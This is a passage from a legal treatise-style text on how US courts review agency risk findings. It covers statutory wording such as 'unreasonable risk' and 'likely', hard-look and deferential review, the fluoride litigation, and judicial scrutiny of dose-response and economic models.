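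The steps are in some tension. The first needs an estimate of risk at low doses, but Bork warned that drawing a straight line down from high doses will show some risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic". He left the choice of method to EPA. When the agency turned to benzene emissions, it proposed numerical values for acceptable risk (Travis 1988).

### Who has to prove it

Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA because Congress had not moved it elsewhere. Congress did move the burden in pesticide law, and Judge Leventhal explained how that works in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides that farmers used heavily on corn.

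EPA had started proceedings to cancel the products' registrations and suspended most uses in the meantime. Suspension requires an "imminent hazard". Leventhal held that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation takes is enough, even if there is no crisis. The harm must also be unreasonable, which EPA decides under the pesticide statute by weighing the product's risks against its economic, social and environmental benefits.

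The evidence of cancer came from five studies of mice and one of rats. EPA also had surveys that found residues in the fat of more than 90 percent of Americans. The agency's hearing judge recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals were conclusively carcinogens even in laboratory animals. The head of EPA overruled him, and the court agreed that requiring conclusive proof was the wrong test.

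Under EPA's rules, the agency first had to produce enough evidence to make a case for suspending the pesticides. The manufacturer, Velsicol, then had to persuade the agency that they were safe. Velsicol lost if the evidence was evenly balanced, whereas OSHA would have lost on evenly balanced evidence about benzene. Once EPA had shown a risk, supporters of the pesticides also had to show that the benefits outweighed that risk.

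Velsicol objected that the APA puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order. Leventhal read that provision as requiring EPA only to come forward with evidence. Stevens later read it as imposing the ordinary burden of proving the case. He explained the pesticide decision by saying that Congress had deliberately shifted the burden there.

The burden of proof applies to the agency's decision. A reviewing court asks only whether substantial evidence supports that decision. Judge Leventhal described substantial evidence as "something less than the weight of the evidence". The support of respectable scientists was enough for EPA, even if other respectable scientists disagreed.

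### "Unreasonable risk" under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals, also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but with a different meaning. Under a 2016 amendment, EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and consider them only when it chooses restrictions. The older text required EPA to weigh costs throughout, and the Fifth Circuit struck down most of an asbestos ban on that basis in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991).

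TSCA also sets a lower threshold for new chemicals and new uses. EPA can issue one kind of order if a use "presents" an unreasonable risk and another if it "may present" one. *What's New?*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes a case in which EPA issued both kinds of order against the same company, for different chemicals.

The 2016 amendments also require a new kind of rule, which restricts a chemical after EPA reviews it and finds the risk too great. The first challenge to such a rule was *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, which concerned a 2024 rule that banned 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride and strictly controlled the rest. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit unanimously vacated the rule and sent it back to EPA (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also vacated the underlying finding of unreasonable risk (Bergeson 2026,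 *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). It rejected EPA's legal and evidentiary justification for the rule.

In May 2025 EPA told the court that it would not defend two of its earlier positions at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). This weakened EPA's case, so the outcome is imperfect evidence of how a fully defended finding would have fared. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated an order that EPA regulate fluoride in drinking water, but Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the panel never decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

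### "Likely" and the right whale

The National Marine Fisheries Service assessed the effect of lobster fishing on North Atlantic right whales when about 368 of them remained. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Service had to use the best available data to decide whether the fishery was "not likely" to jeopardize the species. Only two deaths from 2010 to 2018 could be traced to US fishing gear, but the data were poor. The origin of most entanglements was unknown, and the Service believed that most deaths went unseen.

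The Service assigned half of the untraced and unseen whale deaths to US fisheries. Where the data allowed a range of values, it generally chose one that implied more danger. It concluded that the lobster and crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, and admitted that its model "very likely" overstated the chance of a declining population. It thought Congress required this approach because a 1979 committee report referred to giving "the benefit of the doubt to the species".

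In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), Judge Ginsburg held for the D.C. Circuit that the Service had misread the law, because "likely" means more likely than not and the best available data are not the most pessimistic data. He held that half a sentence in a committee report could not change the law's meaning. "When the Congress wants an agency to apply a precautionary principle, it says so," he wrote, citing the Clean Air Act's margin of safety for air quality standards. He added that worst cases exist on every side, including permanent closure of fisheries and loss of thousands of jobs.

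In 1979 Congress loosened the law by replacing a flat ban on jeopardizing a species with the words "not likely to jeopardize". *Turning Tides*, a commentary from Ecology Law Quarterly, objects that the decision runs against what legislators said about limited data in their report on the same amendments. The report is some evidence of what they expected, but the court's reading fits the enacted text better.

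The ruling is harder to reconcile with the benzene case. Both statutes require the best available evidence, and Stevens thought those words allowed conservative assumptions. One difference is that OSHA's statute also required the standard that "most adequately assures" workers' health. Another is that Stevens required support from reputable science, while the Service relied on modeling that it admitted was very likely wrong. Ginsburg objected to the Service's even split of whale deaths because nobody could tell how it would have divided them without its presumption, but he did not rule out the split as irrational.

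He also considered what he called "brute uncertainty", where the Service cannot attach even rough probabilities to the outcomes. The Service's own rules count only reasonably certain effects, so in such cases it must disregard the possible harm. Lack of knowledge therefore favors the fishery, whereas in the heptachlor case it counted against the manufacturer. The results differ because Congress put the burden on the seller in one statute and required the agency to determine what is likely in the other, and no general principle of precaution explains both.

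According to *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the whale decision requires express statutory words before an agency can apply a precautionary presumption. That is right if "express" includes ordinary words of danger and possibility. The statute in *Ethyl* said "will endanger" and did not mention precaution or margins. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that "may present substantial danger" in another statute does not require certainty of harm.

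### A 2 percent chance under each wording

Suppose experts agree that a product has a 2 percent chance of being lethal. If it is lethal, it will kill 10,000 of the million people exposed to it over ten years; otherwise it will harm nobody. The expected toll is 200 deaths, and each exposed person's risk of death is 1 in 5,000. When this example is applied to the Endangered Species Act, the grave harm is the loss of a species instead of human deaths.

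| Wording | Can the agency act? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| "Endanger" (Clean Air Act) | Probably | Severity can make up for low probability |
| "Significant risk" (workplace safety) | Arguable | Whether a 2 percent chance of a hazard is itself a risk |
| "Unreasonable risk" (pesticides) | Depends on the product | Whether its benefits outweigh the risk |
| "Unreasonable risk" (TSCA) | Arguable | Whether the risk is unreasonable before costs are counted |
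| "Imminent hazard" (pesticides) | Doubtful | Whether 2 percent is a "substantial likelihood" |
| "Ample margin of safety" (hazardous air pollutants) | Probably, once EPA has listed the pollutant | The margin allows for uncertain dangers |
| "Likely" (Endangered Species Act) | No | 2 percent is less than 50 |

Raising the stakes would not help under "likely". A 49 percent chance of losing a species would still fall short.

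"Significant risk" is the hardest standard to apply. Odds of 1 in 5,000 fall between Stevens's two examples, so OSHA could probably defend calling them significant. An employer would answer that the product is 98 percent likely to be harmless, so OSHA cannot show that a hazard probably exists. OSHA would reply that the 2 percent chance that the product is harmful is the risk, and that it has proved that chance exists. The benzene case does not resolve this disagreement, because everyone there accepted that benzene causes leukemia and the dispute was over the dose.

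## Hard-look review and deference on unsettled science

After a court determines how large a risk the statute requires, it must check whether the agency had good grounds for finding a risk that large. Courts review most risk findings under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Judges applying this test say they will not substitute their judgment for the agency's, but the Supreme Court has used it to block an air-pollution plan for 23 states because the agency had not answered one objection.

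### What makes a decision arbitrary

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Carmakers chose automatic belts for nearly all their cars, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave detached. In 1981 the federal car safety agency cancelled the order because it doubted that these belts would save many lives.

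The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it never discussed that option. It also neglected inertia. Because an automatic belt stays fastened unless the driver makes the effort to detach it, more people might end up belted than with ordinary belts. The Court accepted that agencies often have to decide on incomplete data, but it required them to explain why the uncertainty supports their choice rather than merely recite "substantial uncertainty" as a reason.

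A hypothetical case illustrates the four faults listed in the opinion. Suppose Congress tells an agency to ban portable heaters that pose an unreasonable fire risk.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Relying on a factor Congress did not intend | The agency bans an imported heater to protect an American manufacturer |
| Ignoring an important aspect of the problem | It bans a heater without mentioning the cut-off switch that, according to commenters, prevents fires |
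| Giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | It approves a heater because the switch is reliable, though the switch failed half of the agency's own tests |
| Reaching a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view | It bans the red model and approves an identical white one |

The second fault is the most useful to challengers because almost any decision leaves something out, and lawyers can argue that the omission was important.

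Judges have to understand the evidence to spot these faults, and they may then be tempted to decide the question themselves. In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright's opinion for the D.C. Circuit said that close study of the record is compatible with deference. The study is meant "to educate the court", he wrote, so that judges can see which evidence the agency relied on, which it discarded and what choices it had. Judges have to work harder at this in more technical cases, but the court does not thereby become a "superagency" that can replace the expert decision-maker.

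In that case, for example, a judge who had not read the highway studies closely might have mistaken the different results from the two neighborhoods for a contradiction. But Judge Wilkey studied the same record closely and was convinced that EPA was wrong. Wright's position is coherent, but it depends on judges being able to find an argument unpersuasive and still call it reasonable.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

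Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the lead rule, but wrote separately to continue an argument about how closely judges should examine the science.

Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". A judge who has read a few hundred pages on toxicology may wrongly feel able to correct a toxicologist. Bazelon wanted courts to ensure that the agency's process exposed its reasoning to other scientists and the public, who could then find the mistakes.

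Leventhal replied with the formula "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had given judges the job of checking substance and that they had to learn enough to do it, as they already did in patent cases, where few of them start out knowing the technology. His constitutional argument was that courts had allowed Congress to delegate broad powers to agencies partly because judges would make sure that agencies used those powers rationally and within the statute. If judges stopped checking, that justification would fail.

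The phrase "hard look" is also associated with Leventhal. In a 1970 broadcasting case, he wrote that a court should step in when an agency has not taken a hard look at the main problems. Lawyers later also used the phrase for the court's own scrutiny.

Bazelon was right about the danger of overconfident judges, but his solution doesn't avoid the science entirely, because a judge needs some idea of what the important questions are to tell whether a hearing tested them. His approach and Leventhal's would also often produce the same result. If an agency ignores a serious criticism of its main study, Bazelon would see a failure of process and Leventhal would see a gap in the reasoning.

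### Vermont Yankee limits the procedural route

Bazelon soon applied his approach to nuclear waste. The Vermont Yankee reactor was expected to produce well over 100 pounds of radioactive waste a year, some of which would have to stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, began a rulemaking to settle the environmental effects of nuclear fuel for all plants at once. The Commission held a hearing but did not let opponents cross-examine witnesses or demand documents. Its case on long-term storage rested largely on a short statement by one official, Frank Pittman.

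The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, and in 1976 Bazelon wrote the D.C. Circuit opinion striking down the rule's provisions on waste. He concluded that the Commission's procedures had not been "sufficient to ventilate the issues." He suggested several remedies, including limited cross-examination and panels of outside experts, but did not order any particular one.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978). Writing for the Court, Justice Rehnquist held that the APA generally sets the maximum procedures that courts may impose on rulemaking. Agencies may choose to add procedures, but courts may require more only in "extremely rare" circumstances. NRDC argued that complex technical questions and "Issues of Great Public Import" deserved fuller hearings. Rehnquist answered that Congress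 had left that choice to the agencies. He also worried that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial every time.

NRDC tried to save its victory by arguing that the D.C. Circuit had found only that the evidence was insufficient. That argument was hard to reconcile with the 13 pages of procedural suggestions NRDC had earlier sent the Commission, which it called necessary to comply with the ruling.

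The rule could still be challenged for insufficient evidence. A third judge on the panel, Edward Tamm, had thought the procedures adequate but the record too weak, and the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the D.C. Circuit could consider his view. *Vermont Yankee* therefore mostly ruled out Bazelon's approach but still allowed Leventhal's. Courts can also still enforce the procedures the APA requires, and they have read some of them broadly, for example by making agencies disclose the studies they rely on.

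Some commentators played down the ruling or even welcomed it as nearly a win for opponents of nuclear power. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* argues that this was too optimistic, because courts might take the ruling as an instruction to defer more to nuclear licensing decisions, and perhaps to other environmental decisions.

### Baltimore Gas and the waste that would never leak

By the time the waste rule returned to the Supreme Court, the Commission, now called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had revised it twice. The rule centered on Table S-3, a list of the resources used and pollutants released in fueling a typical reactor for a year. Boards licensing individual reactors had to use its figures. In the table, the Commission assumed that nothing would escape from long-term storage of the most dangerous wastes.

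The Commission expected the government to bury the waste in a layer of salt several hundred meters underground. It admitted that water might get in, dissolve the waste and carry it back to the surface, perhaps after an earthquake fault opened, a meteor struck or people dug into the site. It had no site yet, and called the evidence that it would find one "tentative but favorable".

Some of these dangers were easier to quantify than others. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, a lawyer defending the rule said that a meteorite a mile and a quarter wide could contaminate an area within about 11 miles. Such a strike would happen about once in ten trillion years, or a chance of about 1 in 40 million over the next 250,000 years. Estimating the chance that somebody will drill into a forgotten repository in 50,000 years is much harder, because there are no comparable cases to count.

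The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to consider and disclose the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. In 1982 a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that the zero violated this law. The Commission itself acknowledged that the future of the waste was uncertain, but a fixed zero meant that this uncertainty could never count against a license. The panel thought the zero was plainly wrong if it was a finding that storage posed no significant risk.

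In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor's opinion began from a point NRDC had not contested, that safe storage was more likely than not. The Commission had also decided that the remaining doubt was too small to change the outcome for any individual reactor. It was sensible to settle this question once for all plants, since every reactor adds to waste that will go to the same place. The Commission had publicly disclosed the main uncertainties and referred readers to staff studies for more detail.

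O'Connor gave three reasons for finding the assumption reasonable. First, the Commission had made it for a limited purpose and was studying in separate proceedings how and where to store waste. Second, the zero was a single figure in a table that exaggerated other harms, for example by assuming that all the gases in spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". When a court examines that kind of determination, as opposed to simple findings of fact, it "must generally be at its most deferential".

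The opinion is weakest where it balances one error against another. Gas that escapes in the first 20 years and waste that leaks 100,000 years later would harm different people in different ways, so an overestimate of the gas is little evidence about the waste. The staff had better evidence from a model of contaminated water flowing out of a failed repository, in which the consequences were insignificant. O'Connor also had only modest authority for the "most deferential" sentence, citing the leading opinion and the dissent in the benzene case, which the agency had lost.

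The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) contrasted two descriptions of how much the zero assumption mattered. One called it "a single figure in an entire Table", while the other said it meant "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years.

Later courts have often quoted O'Connor's third reason without the other two. That reason was not enough in 2012, when the D.C. Circuit vacated the Commission's finding that a permanent repository for spent reactor fuel would be available when necessary, because the Commission had not examined what would happen if the government never built one. The United States still has no such repository. Frontier-of-science deference covers an agency's prediction, but the agency must still consider what follows if the prediction is wrong, unless it can explain why that doesn't matter to the decision.

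### Policy presented as science

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had already made the main criticism of this kind of deference. He thought the Commission should openly decide whether to license any reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved, and that it was instead using a table of numbers to hide its decision to license them.

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner developed the general argument that agencies present policy choices as science. Science can often show what a chemical does to rats at high doses, but it can't establish what the same chemical does to people at very low ones, or how much risk is acceptable. Agencies fill those gaps with policy choices. Wagner argued that they have good reasons to make these choices look scientific, one being that courts are more likely to leave a decision alone if it looks technical. The public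 then can't see or debate those choices.

In 2011, Emily Hammond Meazell criticized what she called "super deference" on related grounds. Her later article, *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond 2024), traces it mainly to *Baltimore Gas*. She argues that hard-look review makes better use of the strengths of both agencies and courts, because the agency supplies the expertise and the court makes the agency explain itself in terms an outsider can follow. In her account, expertise includes the way specialists from different fields argue with each other and combine their findings, so a court that defers simply because a question is scientific doesn't find out whether the agency did any of that.

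Defenders of deference can accept that risk findings contain a lot of policy. Hammond sets out their reasoning that if agency science is mostly policy, officials who answer to an elected President have a better claim than judges to make that policy. This is a strong argument for letting the agency choose, but it doesn't excuse presenting the choice as a scientific result, because voters then can't hold officials responsible for it.

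Defenders of deference also point to the risk of judicial error, which worried Bazelon. Stricter review could also give agencies even more reason to disguise policy judgments as technical findings and put them in appendices, since they would expect judges to attack every policy judgment they saw. Justice Marshall similarly warned in the benzene case that demanding numbers would lead OSHA to invent them.

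The best evidence that judicial scrutiny can help comes from air quality standards, which courts have reviewed repeatedly since the 1970s. Hammond cites 2015 research by Fisher, Pascual and Wagner that describes a "symbiotic" relationship in which judicial review helped EPA improve the program. But EPA returns to the same pollutants repeatedly, so it has many chances to learn from losing a case, while an agency making its first finding about a new hazard has no such history.

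### Recent Supreme Court cases

Four recent decisions show the current range of judicial deference. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on owning several news outlets in one market, predicting that the change would probably not reduce ownership by women and minorities. The Commission acknowledged that its data were poor. It had asked the public for better evidence and received little. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change because the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies and the prediction was reasonable on the available evidence.

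In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), by contrast, the Supreme Court voted five to four to put an EPA plan on hold. The plan was meant to cut pollution that drifts across state lines, and it relied on one analysis of costs and benefits for 23 states. By the time the case reached the Court, other courts had blocked the basis for including 12 of those states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions EPA meant to address. Commenters had asked what would happen to the analysis if states dropped out, and EPA's main answer was that the rest of the plan would stay in force. The majority thought EPA had probably ignored an important aspect of the problem. Justice Barrett, dissenting, replied that commenters had barely raised the point and that EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states.

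*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) arose from the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to let companies sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. A federal appeals court found that the agency had changed its demands for scientific evidence after the companies applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the agency's earlier guidance had never committed it to accepting a particular kind of study and its refusals were consistent enough with what it had told applicants. The Court sent back the separate question of whether the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans was harmless.

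*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was the most deferential of the four decisions. A federal board had approved an 88-mile crude oil railroad in Utah after producing a 3,600-page environmental study. The study mentioned the extra oil drilling and refining that the railroad might bring but did not fully analyze them. The Supreme Court held, without dissent, that NEPA did not require a full analysis. According to the National Law Review's *Impact on the Environment and Potentially Greater Impact on Administrative Law* (2025), the decision is consistent with *Loper Bright* because *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of ambiguous laws, while *Seven County* concerns an agency's factual and predictive judgments.

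The courts applied the same test in all four cases, and most of the difference between the cases comes from what the agency wrote. The Federal Communications Commission acknowledged the gap in its data and explained why it was going ahead. EPA never directly answered the question about its shrinking plan. An agency is in a much better position when it identifies the weak point in its own case rather than leaving its opponents to find it.

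Even so, *Ohio* is stricter than the other cases. The *Seven County* majority seems unlikely to have halted a project over a question that commenters had barely raised. The difference may be partly because NEPA only regulates procedure, while EPA's plan would have immediately imposed large costs on industry. But the cases also leave judges much freedom to decide which omissions are important, and Barrett's dissent in *Ohio* shows that this choice can determine the outcome.

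Lower courts continue to uphold rules based on contested science. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected challenges by states and business groups to tighter national limits on soot (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). It also denied the Trump administration's request to vacate the rule. That August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, complaining that EPA had not done a "thorough" scientific review (Chemnick 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). Because the Clean Air Act uses the word "thorough," the groups can present their complaint as a question of statutory interpretation, on which EPA gets no deference.

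### How often agencies lose

In a 2011 article, Richard Pierce compared the empirical studies of judicial review and found that courts upheld agencies in roughly 70 percent of cases. The rate varied little with the legal test and was roughly two-thirds under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

The tests could still matter despite these figures, because agencies write their rules with the expected test in mind and opponents tend to sue when they think they can win. A stricter test could therefore change many rules without changing the rate at which agencies lose.

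Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined appeals court rulings on EPA and National Labor Relations Board decisions in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008). They found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were much more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, while judges appointed by Republicans did the reverse. The gap grew when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. This pattern fits the concern of Wright's critics that judges who educate themselves about a record sometimes end up deciding the policy.

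### When the judge makes the risk finding

Under a few statutes, courts do not defer to the agency. Under TSCA, anyone can petition EPA to regulate a chemical. If EPA refuses, the petitioner can sue in a federal trial court, which decides for itself whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Food & Water Watch and other groups used this route to challenge the fluoride that most American water systems add to protect teeth.

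In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the petitioners after hearing expert witnesses in two trials. He found that fluoride at the recommended level, 0.7 milligrams per liter, posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ. He did not find that fluoride at that level certainly lowers IQ; the petitioners only had to show that an unreasonable risk more likely than not existed.

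Chen relied heavily on a review of 72 human studies by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. The review linked fluoride to lower IQ at 1.5 milligrams per liter and above, about twice the level in tap water. A later analysis of pooled data on individual mothers and children estimated a loss of one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams per liter of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine. The median for pregnant American women was 0.8, which at face value means a loss of nearly three points. EPA objected that urine also contains fluoride from tea, toothpaste and other sources. Chen counted fluoride from all sources, much as Wright had counted lead from food.

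Chen then showed that he would reach the same result without the urine study. He took 4 milligrams per liter in drinking water as the hazardous level, which was generous to EPA because there was little dispute about harm at that concentration. EPA usually requires a tenfold margin between the hazardous level and people's exposure because some people are more sensitive. That gives a safe level of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 milligrams per liter, and tap water is above it at 0.7.

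So even a judge who owed EPA no deference used one of its default assumptions, and on this second route that assumption determined the outcome. With a threefold margin, the safe level would have been about 1.3, and tap water would have met it. Chen thought a hundredfold margin was justified, because 4 was the lowest level at which researchers had observed harm, not a level at which they had found none. The choice of margin is partly a policy judgment, whether a judge or an agency makes it.

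Critics attacked the underlying research. *Court Tells EPA to Consider Fluoride Risk, to Dentists' Dismay* (Undark, 2024) reports one critic's claim that the overwhelming majority of the studies had significant flaws or had not been critically examined. Beveridge & Diamond point out that even the federal review called for more research on the fluoride levels found in American tap water. Under ordinary review, EPA could have presented its refusal to act as a reasonable reading of unsettled science, and would have had a much better chance of winning.

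In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated Chen's decision because of how he had run the case, which the court accused him of "commandeering" (opinion attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). After the first trial, in 2020, Chen had put the case on hold to wait for new studies and the final version of the federal review. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence they had already presented, but he refused and held a second trial. The appeals court held that a judge should be a neutral arbiter of the parties' evidence and should not gather his own.

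The panel left the risk finding alone. The groups' lawyer, quoted in E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, said EPA had not challenged it on the facts. If Chen finds that the groups have standing, he must rule again using only the record of the first trial. That excludes the final federal review, published in August 2024, which supported much of his reasoning. The groups had until October 18, 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

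## Judicial review of risk estimates that come from models

In the fluoride case, Judge Chen derived a safe level from a hazardous one with a single division. Most findings about chemicals take more steps, because the doses that scientists have studied are far above those that most people receive. Agencies use models to estimate the risk at lower doses. *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner 2003) describes a model as a set of data inputs and assumed relationships that turn those inputs into a prediction. Ideally, those relationships rest on good studies, but in public health they often rest on untested theory or a policy choice, so a company that dislikes the result has many assumptions to challenge.

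### From rats to a risk figure

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that installers pumped into the walls of houses and that gave off formaldehyde gas. The Commission followed the usual steps to estimate the cancer risk. The Fifth Circuit described those steps in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), which struck down the ban.

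The Commission started with hazard data, meaning evidence that a substance causes disease at some dose. A chemical industry institute had exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 parts per million (ppm) of formaldehyde, six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer.

The Commission then used a computer model called Global 79 to estimate a dose-response curve, which gives the extra risk at each dose, and to extend that curve far below 14.3 ppm. Under the model's assumptions, the risk at low doses falls in a straight line to zero, so any dose carries some risk. The Commission also assumed that a given concentration of the gas affects people and rats equally. The industry objected that the same concentration affects even mice and rats differently.

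The exposure estimate came from measurements in 1,164 insulated homes. The Commission put the average at 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without the foam. The rats had breathed nearly 180 times as much as people in the insulated homes.

Combining the curve with the exposure gives the risk to one person. For someone who spends 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years, Global 79 estimated the extra risk of cancer at between 0 and 51 in a million. Multiplying by the number of people exposed gives the population risk, which here means up to 51 extra cancers among a million residents. The 51 is an upper limit rather than a best guess. By the court's account, the range from 0 to 51 had a 95 percent chance of containing the true risk.

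### Two curves through the same data

An error in the exposure estimate might double or halve the final risk figure, but the choice of dose-response curve can determine whether that figure is above zero.

Suppose researchers expose 100 rats to a chemical at 100 ppm and another 100 at 50 ppm. The chemical causes tumors in 40 rats in the first group and 19 in the second. One model is a straight line from zero, with risk = 0.004 × dose. The other assumes that the body repairs all the damage from doses below 10 ppm. Above that threshold, risk = 0.4 × (dose − 10) ÷ 90.

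| Dose | Tumors observed per 100 rats | Straight line predicts | Threshold model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ppm | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 ppm | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.01 ppm | Not tested | 0.004 | 0 |

Chance alone can easily shift the count in a group of 100 rats by three or four tumors, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either model. If 5 million people breathe 0.01 ppm all their lives and respond as the rats do, the straight-line model predicts a risk of 0.004 × 0.01, or 40 in a million, for each person. That is 200 cancers in total, while the threshold model predicts none. An agency needs evidence about how the chemical causes cancer to choose between the models. Without that evidence, it has to use a default assumption, a standing choice that fills a gap in the science.

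For carcinogens, US agencies have usually assumed that risk is proportional to dose, even at low doses. Ordinary air contains a little formaldehyde, so the Commission had to acknowledge that, on this assumption, ordinary air also causes cancer, though less often than air in homes insulated with the foam. That could be true, but it means we learn very little from a finding that the foam poses *some* risk.

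The choice between the two curves was the decisive issue in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*, a D.C. Circuit case from 2000. Chloroform forms when utilities disinfect drinking water with chlorine. EPA normally set its health goal for a carcinogen at zero, as the straight line implies. But in early 1998 it concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a threshold, and it suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. By the end of the year it had returned to zero, saying it wanted to consult its scientific advisers further.

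The court vacated EPA's goal of zero for chloroform. The Safe Drinking Water Act told EPA to use the best available science, and EPA had already concluded that this science showed chloroform has a threshold. The chance that later evidence might point the other way was no reason to disregard that conclusion. The court held EPA to its own conclusion and did not decide for itself whether a threshold exists. Because EPA had reached a conclusion, there was no gap in the evidence for the default assumption to fill.

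### What courts ask of a model

Judges accept that every model simplifies. In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit repeated its usual test, under which it rejects a model only if the model has "no rational relationship" to the data. In other cases, the same court has looked for a rational relationship between the model and what it represents, such as a pollutant's known behavior. These requirements differ because a curve can fit one factory's measurements very well and still be useless for a factory with a different process.

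The agency also has to explain and defend its model. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit required an agency to set out its assumptions and methods and give a "complete analytic defense", with a reasoned response to each objection. This duty matters because judges can't test a model themselves, so they depend on opponents to find its weak points and on the agency to answer.

McGarity and Wagner reviewed three decades of challenges to EPA's models and found that when a challenge succeeded, the agency had almost always given vague answers to plausible, well-documented criticism. Opponents usually lose if they merely say that a model could be more accurate, but they usually win if they show that it fails in a particular case and the agency has no evidence to the contrary. Modelers call the conditions for which they designed a model its "application niche", and courts defer much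 less when an agency uses a model outside it.

An agency must disclose its model in time for the public to criticize it. In *McLouth Steel*, EPA used a model of groundwater contamination to decide that a steel company's waste was hazardous. EPA had mentioned the model too briefly to give the company fair notice, and then treated the model's basic propositions as settled. The court held that EPA should have opened the model to public comment.

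The Fourth Circuit dismissed tobacco companies' challenge to EPA's 1992 assessment of secondhand smoke because courts review only agency actions with legal consequences. Opponents of a risk estimate generally have to wait until an agency uses it in a rule.

*Misunderstanding Models* (2010) criticizes legal doctrine for treating models as largely accurate representations of reality, when they are simplified views of a small part of it. Requiring an agency to give a "complete" defense of its model can encourage that mistake. On a sensible reading of the requirement, the agency has to defend its use of the model for a particular purpose, which is easier than defending the model as a true description of the world.

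### Simplified models that survived

*Sierra Club* concerned EPA's 1979 limits on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. EPA let plants that burned low-sulfur coal remove as little as 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide, while the Sierra Club wanted all new plants to remove at least 90 percent. EPA relied on an economic model of the power industry, which projected national emissions of about 20.6 million tons in 1995 under either standard. The stricter standard would make new plants more expensive, so utilities would keep their old, dirtier plants running longer.

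This result depended on assuming that utilities choose whatever costs least. The D.C. Circuit was wary of such models and warned that small changes to a key assumption can change the results drastically, but it upheld the rule. EPA had published its assumptions, revised some of them after comments, and rerun the model with figures closer to the Sierra Club's. With higher oil prices and fewer nuclear plants, the stricter standard did lower emissions, by 100,000 tons, at an estimated extra cost of $1.8 billion. EPA disclosed this and explained why it would still choose the flexible standard. The judges found EPA's awareness of the model's limits reassuring.

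The model was cruder in the D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). To estimate whether small refineries could afford to use less lead, EPA's contractor treated them all as one average refinery. This in effect assumed that refineries could trade gasoline components freely and at no cost, so that those with modern equipment made up for those without. The contractor admitted that the model therefore understated the cost. EPA never worked out how many refineries could buy the components they needed.

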